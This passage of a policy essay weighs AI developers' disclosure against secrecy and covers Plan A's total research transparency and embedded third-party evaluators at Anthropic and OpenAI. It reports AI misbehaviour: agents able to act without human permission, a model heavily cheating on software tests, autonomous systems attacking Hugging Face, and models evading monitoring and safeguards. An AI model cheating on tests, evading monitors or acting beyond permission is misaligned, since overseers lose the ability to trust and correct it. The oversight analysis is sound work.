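| Fall in the chance of disaster | 2 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| Rise in the chance of disaster | 3 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| Expected benefit of publishing | 2 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Expected cost of publishing | 3 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Benefit minus cost | −1 | −1,000 | +2,000 |

When the harm becomes a thousand times greater and nothing else changes, publishing goes from a slightly bad idea to a very bad one. It becomes a good idea only in the last column, where outsiders become much more useful and the information becomes only slightly more dangerous.

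Fixed costs are an exception. Suppose instead that publishing lowered the chance of harm by 3 points and raised it by 2, but preparing the document used staff time worth 5 units. Publishing would be a waste for the weak system, at a net −4, and clearly worthwhile for the powerful one, at +995. So it makes sense to ask for more paperwork from developers of powerful systems, as long as it reduces the danger on balance.

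Higher stakes alone cannot justify either more disclosure or less. Bostrom's case for withholding methods late in AI development also depends on probabilities that change as AI advances, since he expects methods published late to make the race between developers closer than methods published early would. Supporters of disclosure need an equally specific account of why outside scrutiny becomes more useful as AI advances.

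### What changes as AI becomes more powerful

As AI becomes more powerful, fewer people inside a company may know about its best system. Today many employees can use a new model and notice when it misbehaves. Kokotajlo expects better security to divide staff into sealed groups, and a reply to *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from July 2026, warns that even safety researchers at the leading company could lose access at the most important time. Security against spies would then also keep many potential internal critics from seeing the system, which would make access for each outsider more valuable. This had not happened at Anthropic by early 2026, when it released Mythos Preview broadly inside the company. It is still a forecast, and a company could avoid it by keeping its own safety staff informed.

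There may also be less time to correct mistakes. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and explains why the same lag could matter more later. If a company's best model doubles in usefulness every six months, a six-month-old model is half as useful as the newest one. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, a six-month-old model is only one sixty-fourth as useful.

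The essay illustrates this with projections from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In June 2028, the best internal model would make software research 2.8 times as fast, compared with about twice as fast for a model three months older. By May 2029, the speedups would be 1,700 times and 84 times. The essay says these figures probably overstate the gap for outsiders, who also do other kinds of work. But the effect does not depend on such extreme numbers. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month delay hides about as much progress as a year's delay used to.

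Governments react slowly to advances in AI. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. If outsiders learn of a dangerous capability only when a company releases the model, they may have little time to prepare, and the company may already be using its successor. In Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore says he wants companies to disclose capabilities closer to when they notice them. For example, early notice could let security firms repair software before attackers can use a similar model.

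Rapid AI progress also limits what disclosure can achieve. A public that learns of a breakthrough in March cannot do much about it by April if it has no laws or procedures ready. This is a reason to agree well in advance on disclosure rules and on how to respond to a worrying report.

The clearest change is that powerful systems may be less visible by default. When a model is public, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. OpenAI's own tests missed that a 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but the problem was obvious to people using the model. A model used only inside a company doesn't get this outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper describe the result as circular, because regulators need information to know where to look but can get it only through oversight.

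They add that companies often run internal models, including versions trained to comply with any request, with fewer safeguards and more access than customers get. An internal system can also change continuously, with no release date to prompt new tests. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. Forum users discussing it under *joanv's shortform* noticed that it seemed to have come out on the day staff began using Mythos Preview. The report was out of date almost at once, though the company may not yet have known how capable the new model was.

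Once the most important use of AI is research inside the company, a developer has to disclose more just to keep outsiders as well informed as they were before. Outsiders can learn a lot about a public chatbot without the company's help, but to understand internal use they need information that used to hardly matter. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting, for instance, how long internal models work without human direction and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also suggest reporting benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

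Some risks of disclosure also grow as AI becomes more capable. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company reveals that it has shifted a lot of computing power to internal research, its rivals could feel pushed to do the same. They also warn that details of safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them. A weak model could not have made much use of such details. Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish summaries and show the sensitive parts only to regulators and trusted examiners.

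The case for disclosing more is therefore much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Outsiders have more need to know what internal models can do, how staff use them and what went wrong, and most of this would give limited help to competitors. A new training method could help them a great deal, especially near the end of a race, and the argument based on fewer insiders, less time and lower visibility does not show that developers should publish it.

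### Could a company make a leap in secret?

Many people doubt that a company could reach AGI without others noticing, because it would need huge data centres, a lot of money and staff who keep quiet. One reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* added that progress is fairly predictable. In this reader's view, everyone knows that AI needs better memory, fewer errors and the ability to work on longer tasks, so a company nine months ahead would presumably be ahead on those. The essay's author, Kokotajlo, accepts that secrecy would fail if training AGI required learning from millions of customers.

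So far, companies have been less secretive than Kokotajlo predicted. OpenAI announced its mathematical results in October 2026 without releasing the model behind them, and Anthropic has volunteered estimates of how much of its research is now led by AI. Companies have reason to publicize their progress, since the news attracts investors and staff. However, none of these systems meets Kokotajlo's definition of AGI, and the companies choose what to reveal and could stop if publicity began to threaten them.

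The worry also applies if progress is gradual, because smooth progress inside a company could still look abrupt from outside. If a company releases a model every six months and its research becomes four times as fast, each release will contain roughly as much improvement as two years of releases used to. Outsiders might predict the direction of progress correctly but badly misjudge its speed.

Rumours are a poor substitute for published results. In the same discussion, another reader thought that investors and people in the industry would mostly know what was happening, but that everyone else could dismiss it as hype. After years of extravagant claims about AI, people might not believe an employee who announced that the company's models had begun improving themselves. Outsiders can see a new data centre from the air, but they cannot tell whether its chips are being used to serve customers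 or to do research. Even if they guessed correctly that a company had AGI, they would not know whether the system was safe.

The burden people accept to prevent a secret leap should depend on how likely one is. A company whose leaders think such a leap is impossible loses almost nothing by promising not to attempt it, and publishing a few internal test scores takes little effort. Giving 10,000 researchers access to every internal model would be far more burdensome and reveal more to rivals, so someone who thinks a leap is unlikely could reasonably support the promise and the published scores but oppose the access.

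## The proposal to publish almost all AI research

The measures Kokotajlo proposed in 2025 would have left most training methods secret. In July 2026 he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project went further in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that sets out how they think the United States should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized it as calling for slower research, forced transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

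The second element, called total research transparency, would have developers publish nearly all frontier AI research, including code, algorithms and documentation, while keeping the weights secure. This is the strongest form of the disclosure view because it covers the methods themselves.

The proposal is also nearly the reverse of DeepSeek's release of R1, since anyone could read how a developer trained a model but nobody could copy the model itself. It would keep models private because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one from published code.

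In a 2015 blog post, Scott Alexander imagined Dr Amoral downloading Dr Good's designs. He later wrote some of Plan A and presented it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China would have almost all the world's AI chips under inspection, so someone like Dr Amoral would struggle to find enough hardware to use the designs.

### The agreement it assumes

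In the scenario, AI is close to automating its own research by the late 2020s, and the American government believes it cannot slow down unless China does too. In 2029 the president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded that July, Kokotajlo said that he and his co-authors gave something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

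The two countries do not trust each other, so the agreement is meant to be one that neither could break unnoticed. Alexander explains that both governments could send inspectors to follow every new chip, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records, and most of those chips are in enormous datacentres that are hard to hide. All the chips they found would go to datacentres that the other country could inspect.

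The authors estimate that this would account for about 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a project hidden from the agreement would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. That is one reason they do not want to delay superintelligence for much longer than a decade.

Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first monitoring devices would cost several billion dollars, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new datacentre. Inspectors could start without the devices by unplugging chips and checking that they were cold, but customers couldn't then use those chips. In the scenario, both countries stop training new models for about six months while they install the equipment.

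The finance writer Dave Friedman doubts that such an agreement can do without trust. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he points out that each government would still have to trust the other's initial count of its chips, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. He adds that the project's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or behind schedule.

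If the agreement collapsed, the two countries would have far more computing power than when they signed it, so a new race would be faster. The proposal would therefore also let each country threaten to destroy the other's new datacentres, for example through chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code.

### What the public could see

The plan separates inference datacentres, which run finished models for customers, from research datacentres, which train new models and run experiments. The research datacentres are therefore where a dangerous leap in capability could happen. Companies would still own and operate both kinds, but several would share each research campus, where American and Chinese monitors would make sure the companies logged everything they did.

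The logs and files would go into three databases:

- The opaque internal database holds weights, the numbers a model produces while it runs, some training data and some training settings. Nobody can look inside it directly, including the company's own researchers.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI models. Only people inside the campus can read it directly, but anyone outside can ask for material from it.
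- The transparent public database records everything that enters or leaves the campus, including researchers' activities and the public's requests. Anyone can read it.

Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research datacentres and get the same access as a company's researchers. A university group could watch a model's loss fall during training, experiment on a half-trained version, or ask an AI to search the internal records and write a report. A group that suspected a model was learning to deceive its testers could therefore investigate before training finished.

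The public would see less of the training data than of the code. The authors accept that most of the data would sit in the opaque database, where outsiders could examine it only with the help of AI. This gap is significant because developers shape a model's behaviour through data as well as code. Someone trying to explain a model's political bias, for instance, might find nothing odd in the code and then have to trust an AI's account of millions of documents.

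### Why code could leave and weights could not

The proposal would limit the total data leaving a research campus to about one megabyte (a million bytes) per second. If a model's weights took up one terabyte (a trillion bytes), copying them out would take about 11.6 days and use the entire connection throughout. A 10-megabyte file of training code would take ten seconds.

A thief could not use the whole connection for 11.6 days without anyone noticing, because the public database would record the traffic. The thief would have to disguise the weights, and if they could hide the weights in 1% of the outgoing data, the theft would take a little over three years. The model would probably be out of date by then.

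Alexander writes that smuggling a model out over the network would take decades. At the cap of one megabyte per second, the full connection could carry about 31.5 terabytes a year, so this is true only if the model is very large or the thief can use only a small part of the connection. The cap is also only one layer of protection, because companies would have to send finished weights to the inference datacentres over a much faster link, which would be an obvious target.

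Space on the slow connection would be scarce, so the proposal is to auction it and post free copies online of everything exported. A small nonprofit could then read what a rich company had paid to export. But the nonprofit might struggle to get its own requests through, and a company could try to outbid critics looking for something embarrassing.

### Four ways to handle research

The AI Futures Project compares total research transparency with three alternatives.

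| Option | Who can study new research | What leaves the research site | New models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Nearly all methods; weights go only to inference datacentres | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site | Redacted reports, weights for inference, and the researchers themselves | Yes |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on the site | Weights for inference | Yes |
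| Halt to large-scale research | Nobody, as there is none | Nothing new | No |

Filtered transparency would keep files inside the site, but people could still leave with ideas they remembered. Algorithmic security would address this by forbidding researchers and auditors to leave or send messages. It would ban even written reports, because someone could hide stolen data in the text, so the rest of the world would have to trust the auditors inside. Even with these restrictions, the authors guess that about 14% of progress in algorithms would leak, compared with 67% under total research transparency.

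A halt would be the easiest option to verify, because inspectors would only need to know where the chips were and whether anyone was using them for large-scale research, not what the research contained. The authors take this option seriously but prefer slower development, mainly because they doubt a halt would last.

Plan A's proponents chose total research transparency because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. Under the plan, governments would have to decide which capabilities were too dangerous and which new training techniques to ban. If companies kept their research secret, the only experts on the latest systems would work for the companies the government was trying to regulate. Officials could ask rival companies for advice, and these would readily point out each other's recklessness, but all of them might oppose rules that restricted the whole industry. If the research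 were public, academics and nonprofits could publish their own analyses, and officials could learn from the resulting debate.

In one example from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model pick up skills while customers were using it. This would be very valuable commercially, but it would undermine safety cases based on pre-release tests. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice the result and argue about it publicly. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents eventually agree to ban it in both countries. Under a more secretive system, the Americans might have learned of the technique only once the company was selling it.

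In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR supports the proposal from her experience working on a report about the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models. METR had to show in advance how each question related to this risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the material, and when the evaluators later talked to a wider range of experts, they heard many considerations they had missed. This is good evidence that narrow access slows down thinking about safety, but weaker evidence for publishing everything, since a larger group of examiners with freer access might have raised the same points.

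Kokotajlo also cites role-playing exercises. His group has run about a hundred of them. In one, the players restricted computing power without finding out what researchers were using it for. They made little progress on safety over several years, and then a new administration lifted the restrictions and lost control of the AI. But the players in these exercises act on their own beliefs about AI, so the result mostly shows that the story is coherent.

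He told 80,000 Hours that his co-authors thought total research transparency would be nice to have but that more normal auditing would probably be enough. He disagreed because he did not trust normal auditors.

### Drawbacks the authors accept

Publishing methods would help covert projects. The authors' main answer is to slow the discovery of new methods. Both governments would discourage research into better algorithms and get most of the improvement in AI from additional computing power, which inspectors can count. The authors prefer this to secrecy because they think it is very hard to keep methods from a determined state.

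Companies might also avoid research that could make them look bad. A company that tests its model for blackmail or sabotage today can decide what to do with the results, but under this proposal everyone would see them. The company might stop testing, or run only tests that it expected the model to pass. The paper calls this "safety theater" and says filtered transparency would discourage such research less, because fewer people would see the results. However, outsiders could buy computing time and run the tests that a company avoided. The problem would be worst for tests that are expensive or that only the company's staff know to try.

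The authors also expect strong opposition from leading AI companies and much of the American executive branch. Kokotajlo thinks total research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan. However, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI liked the push for transparency and wider access, although he did not agree with everything in the plan.

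### Who settles a disagreement

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn welcomes the idea that people outside AI companies should know how developers train their models. But in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, 1a3orn argues that the proposal is only half an agreement. It explains in detail how each country would see what the other was doing and how it could destroy the other's datacentres, but not how the two would settle a dispute before it came to that. In the continual learning example, the presidents shout, bargain and threaten until one gives way, and 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

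International agreements usually narrow what countries have to bargain about. The World Trade Organization, for example, settles disputes through a procedure meant to produce different results from a contest of power. 1a3orn suspects that the authors left out such a procedure because China would reject any version the United States would accept.

One of the authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better idea. He said the countries would be better off arguing case by case with good information than racing in secret. Kokotajlo hopes they would develop a more formal process over time.

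This reply works as a comparison with an unrestrained race, but it does not answer 1a3orn's point about whether anyone would sign. A government would accept a definite danger, that its rival could cripple much of its economy, in return for protection against one it might not believe in. Shared research would help with some disputes, such as whether a company had secretly trained a forbidden model. It would help less with disputes about whether a new technique was dangerous, because experts can read the same code and disagree. 1a3orn contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show whether missiles are in the air.

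### Government surveillance of AI use

Governments would monitor the data passing through inference datacentres to make sure that no one was secretly training models there. 1a3orn objects that officials could then read almost anything people did with AI, at a time when, the authors expect, most of the economy will run on it. Kokotajlo says customers' conversations should stay private, and the plan allows some of them to run under "zero data retention", meaning the company keeps no record.

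According to 1a3orn, this protection would cover very little. The plan would cap it worldwide at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. Another 100 million would run with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion with none. If the world used all of this capacity, about one chip in a million would have the full guarantee. The plan would also ban new advanced models with public weights, so people could not avoid monitoring by running such a model on their own machines. It includes elaborate threats to stop governments from leaving the agreement, but nothing similar to make governments respect privacy.

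One author replied that the plan would still work reasonably well with a much larger private share and without the ban on public weights. He also thought surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments controlled AI in secret. Another reader pointed out that the American government can already, in theory, read conversations with models that run on large companies' servers. A third answered that officials currently have to demand stored records from a company and give a reason, whereas Plan A would give them access through the hardware.

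The privacy problem comes from monitoring inference, not from publishing research. A country could require companies to publish their training methods without inspecting anyone's conversations. But the proposal relies on monitoring to stop people from using the published methods in secret, so publication would be more dangerous without it.

### What companies and the United States would lose

The METR evaluator accepts that the proposal would essentially wipe out the AI companies' extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Friedman thinks this makes an agreement almost impossible. China would find Plan A attractive because it would get American methods and time to catch up, and Washington would reject it for the same reasons. If the terms were changed to preserve a large American lead, China would see the agreement as a way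 to hold it back. Better inspections cannot solve this, because each side could be sure the other was complying and still dislike the terms.

Kokotajlo agrees that publication would in some ways be a gift to China. But he thinks China is probably getting the methods anyway, so the United States would be giving up less than it seems. The United States would also keep its lead in computing power. This makes the plan easier for the United States to accept, but it gives China less reason to agree, since China would not concede much for methods it could already steal. China would then need other reasons to want the agreement, such as fear of losing control of AI or of falling permanently behind.

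1a3orn is not sure that China will feel this fear. He estimates that American models are about eight months ahead, and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. One of the authors conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but added that the United States would then have more. Mowshowitz also doubts that the two countries would find terms they could both accept, though he notes that many peace treaties looked impossible until the parties signed them.

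Kokotajlo does not expect the companies to publish voluntarily, but he thinks the two governments could force them to. The companies would keep their datacentres, customers and staff, but the authors accept that the plan would greatly reduce company profits, at least at first.

### Publishing cannot be undone

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, complained that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error. The AI Futures Project answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the opposite was true. It argued elsewhere in the exchange that the plan would give the world about ten more years to experiment with AI and ways of regulating it.

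The answer is convincing about the slowdown, which governments could end whenever they wanted, but not about publication. A commenter on the forum post *AI 2040 Plan A* argued that people this uncertain about AI should prefer policies they can later change. Another commenter raised the danger, which RAND's researchers had described, of people using cheap new techniques to strengthen models with public weights. Inspecting large datacentres would not prevent this.

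One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post feared that someone would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict research papers, much as the American government restricts information about military radar and nuclear weapons. Under his proposal, only researchers with security clearances would see advanced work, and Chinese and American officials would be present in each other's laboratories.

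One author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge safety cases. Another reader pointed out that if both governments knew of such an algorithm and the public did not, either could secretly run it on a small number of hidden chips, and the agreement would probably break down. Publishing the algorithm would not solve this, and would let many more people run it. The case for total research transparency therefore depends partly on advanced AI continuing to need large datacentres.

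### Publishing without an agreement

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. He sees a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, before the scenario's agreement begins. This raises the question of whether the United States should make its companies publish their methods without waiting for China.

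Some benefits would not depend on China. Outsiders could check American companies' safety cases and notice when a company was exploiting a loophole in American law. But the main protections against misuse of the published methods would be missing. Chinese companies could use the methods immediately in datacentres that no American could inspect, and American researchers would keep discovering new methods to publish. The United States would also have given away something it could have offered in negotiations.

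Kokotajlo's argument for acting first is that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they copy so many American ideas. Publishing almost all research could undo some of that slowdown, depending on how many of the important methods Chinese companies already get. Publishing would change little if they already get nearly all of them, but if they get only half, it would give them the rest.

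His recommendations for the near future are therefore more modest. He suggests that companies use about 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research, a split he thinks a government could check fairly easily. Companies would also tell the public more about how they train their models, and would tell government auditors even more. Friedman also proposes small first steps with China: advance notice of certain activities, limited visits to civilian datacentres and shared tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

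Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, has said that the plan could work with less than total research transparency. If full publication proves politically impossible, he would be very happy with several independent auditors who could see a company's detailed records instead of relying on its answers. The METR evaluator thinks this is the most likely outcome, and developing such an auditing system is already her job.

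## Giving selected examiners access without publishing methods

The independent auditors Kokotajlo would accept in place of full publication already exist on a small scale. They test unreleased models and read confidential documents, then publish their conclusions without explaining how the company trains its models. Supporters of this middle course think a few competent people can check a safety claim on everyone else's behalf. If a company says it never rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, an examiner can search the training records to confirm this, and competitors learn almost nothing they can use. The public's trust in the answer should depend on which records the examiner could see and how freely he or she could write about them.

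### Early proposals

Bostrom proposed an early version of this middle course in a 2017 paper, where he favours openness about safety techniques but is warier of releasing source code. If a developer published only its safety techniques, other developers could copy the good ones. But they could not tell whether the developer had applied them properly to its own model, because they could not see its code, training records and weights.

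METR's June 2025 essay *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* suggested that developers share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, including models they have not released. According to a summary by PulseAugur, an AI news site, METR proposed several tiers of disclosure. A company could share sensitive material with government bodies, with outside researchers, or through trusted intermediaries, without making the details public.

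METR acknowledged, as Plan A did a year later, that disclosure could help competitors and discourage companies from looking for dangers. Examiners who run their own tests reduce the second problem, because the company no longer decides alone what to look for.

The following month, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed legal requirements that would apply only to the largest developers, perhaps those with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Each developer would publish a document explaining how it assesses and reduces severe risks, and certify that it was following it. When it released a model, it would also publish a system card summarizing its tests, the results and the safeguards it added. It could redact sensitive parts of both documents.

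The framework would leave methods private, along with most of the raw evidence behind the test results. It would also reveal little about a model that a company used only internally, because the system card is due when the model is released. Anthropic proposes making it illegal for a company to lie about following its own document. Existing whistleblower laws would then protect an employee who reported the lie. Enforcing the rules this way would take few resources, but it relies on an employee noticing the lie and being willing to report it. The core requirements do not include an outside examiner.

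### A trial at four companies

METR had meanwhile begun to act as a trusted intermediary itself. To review Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The next exercise covered four companies, and METR wrote the assessment rather than reviewing a company's own.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Each also answered a questionnaire and provided non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were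 improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their confidential information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to operate without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly have started doing so on a small scale, but could not have kept it going against a determined effort to stop them. It expected this limit to weaken substantially in the coming months.

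According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks, and incidents that companies had reported privately, in addition to the companies' answers. This breadth let METR put an upper limit on the danger without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects. A company's system card could not have set such a limit for the industry, since it covers only that company's model.

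The trial also shows how an examiner can report a fact about methods without revealing them. Monitoring a model's reasoning works much better if the model has to write its reasoning down, but some possible designs would let it do long chains of reasoning internally. When METR asked, all four companies said they did not use such designs. The public learned something important about four confidential architectures from their answers, which revealed very little to competitors. But METR relied on what the companies told it, which an examiner with access to the code could have checked.

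The agreements gave the companies considerable protection. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public. The companies could redact or anonymize that information, and METR mentioned a redaction explicitly only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report. METR had needed such approval for some earlier evaluations.

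Four companies finished, but because any company could withdraw silently, a reader can't know whether a fifth started and left when it saw the questions. The right to withdraw also gave the companies some power over METR during the work, because losing one of four participants would have damaged the report. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected its judgement. It challenged relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

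The main finding may still be right despite these omissions. METR stands by it, and it is unflattering to the companies. The omissions matter more to a reader who wants to know which of the four companies was most careless, because the report avoided comparing them.

### Questions the examiners could not ask

This exercise prompted the METR evaluator's complaint in Planned Obsolescence about having to justify every question in advance. METR could ask whether a company used a particular design that worried METR, but it could not ask for a full description of the training process.

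Giving examiners a developer's answers to a questionnaire, but not access to its methods, works for dangers they already suspect. It is much worse for finding new ones, which may be the most important in a young field, because a developer can answer honestly and still leave out a weakness that nobody has thought about.

Confidentiality also limited whom the examiners could talk to. The METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems could not tell even his manager how the work was going, though they met regularly. If he had misunderstood something, no colleague could have corrected him.

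The companies set the first of these limits in their terms, and they could remove it at any time by letting examiners ask anything. The second is harder to remove. A company can clear twenty examiners instead of one, but each additional person could leak the methods, and with enough examiners the arrangement would no longer be confidential.

The terms also varied between projects. In June 2026, a month after the four-company report, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. They approved it even though it included an embarrassing result. METR had detected more cheating on its software tests than with any public model it had evaluated in the same way, so much that the model's ability was hard to measure. Outsiders cannot know, however, whether OpenAI had other material removed.

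### Examiners inside the companies

In the summer of 2026, autonomous systems that OpenAI was developing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The essay adds that some of the worst dangers come from internal use, long before release, and that many depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An outsider who gets a nearly finished model a few weeks before launch cannot examine any of this. The essay concludes that outside evaluators should work inside companies with the same access as employees.

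By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised something similar. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

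Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf. It announced in October that it had started giving this level of access to a team from METR. People already disagree about what should stay private. Ritchie asked AI companies to disclose the computing power used for training first, but Anthropic lists it as sensitive.

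Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has no veto over their conclusions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

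A developer's right to redact can be powerful even without a veto. After Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report on its research, the examiners could still say what they believed, but readers could not judge for themselves whether the evidence supported it.

OpenAI instead divided the work among four organisations, each with an agreed subject. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares their terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic.

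| Examiner | Scale | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models, and its safety practices | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI may request redactions; it must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
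| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | METR sets its priorities, but only within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions; no published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | What happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

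OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. In September it had already listed seven principles for outside assessors, one of which would give a company time to fix problems before a report came out, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers routinely accept such delays so that attackers do not learn of a flaw before it is fixed. Such delays are harder to justify when the finding is about a company's carelessness, because it gives attackers nothing to exploit.

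Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for examiner access. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see selected alignment tests, many records of earlier test and training runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment for the work and has editorial control over its report.

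However, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI has no general veto over the report, but this rule has the same effect for these models. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions. So if Transluce finds a problem with an internal model, some people outside the company's management will learn of it, but the public will not learn of it from Transluce.

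Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another condition, under which Apollo Research cannot publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

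### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz says OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise, though he welcomes the programme and thinks the four organisations are good choices. He says Goodfire's role is much like contract work because it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing." Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

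METR's questionnaire has the same weakness. An employee who knows about a security gap is the person most likely to mention it unprompted, but may not want to if the employer has to be told about the conversation first.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees and had a way to get official statements about things they had learned informally. Its frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The terms are compatible with both descriptions, because an assessor might read the source code for a large training run and still not know what worries the engineers who wrote it.

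Gyges (2026) raised a more basic objection to Anthropic's arrangement in September, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too many personal connections to the company, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

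METR's record suggests that friendly examiners can still find embarrassing problems. In October, for example, one of its employees and one from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also has money to hire more people, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of bank supervisors, whom a bank can't dismiss for writing a report it dislikes. An AI company can end a voluntary arrangement or decline to renew it. A legal duty to admit auditors would take away that choice.

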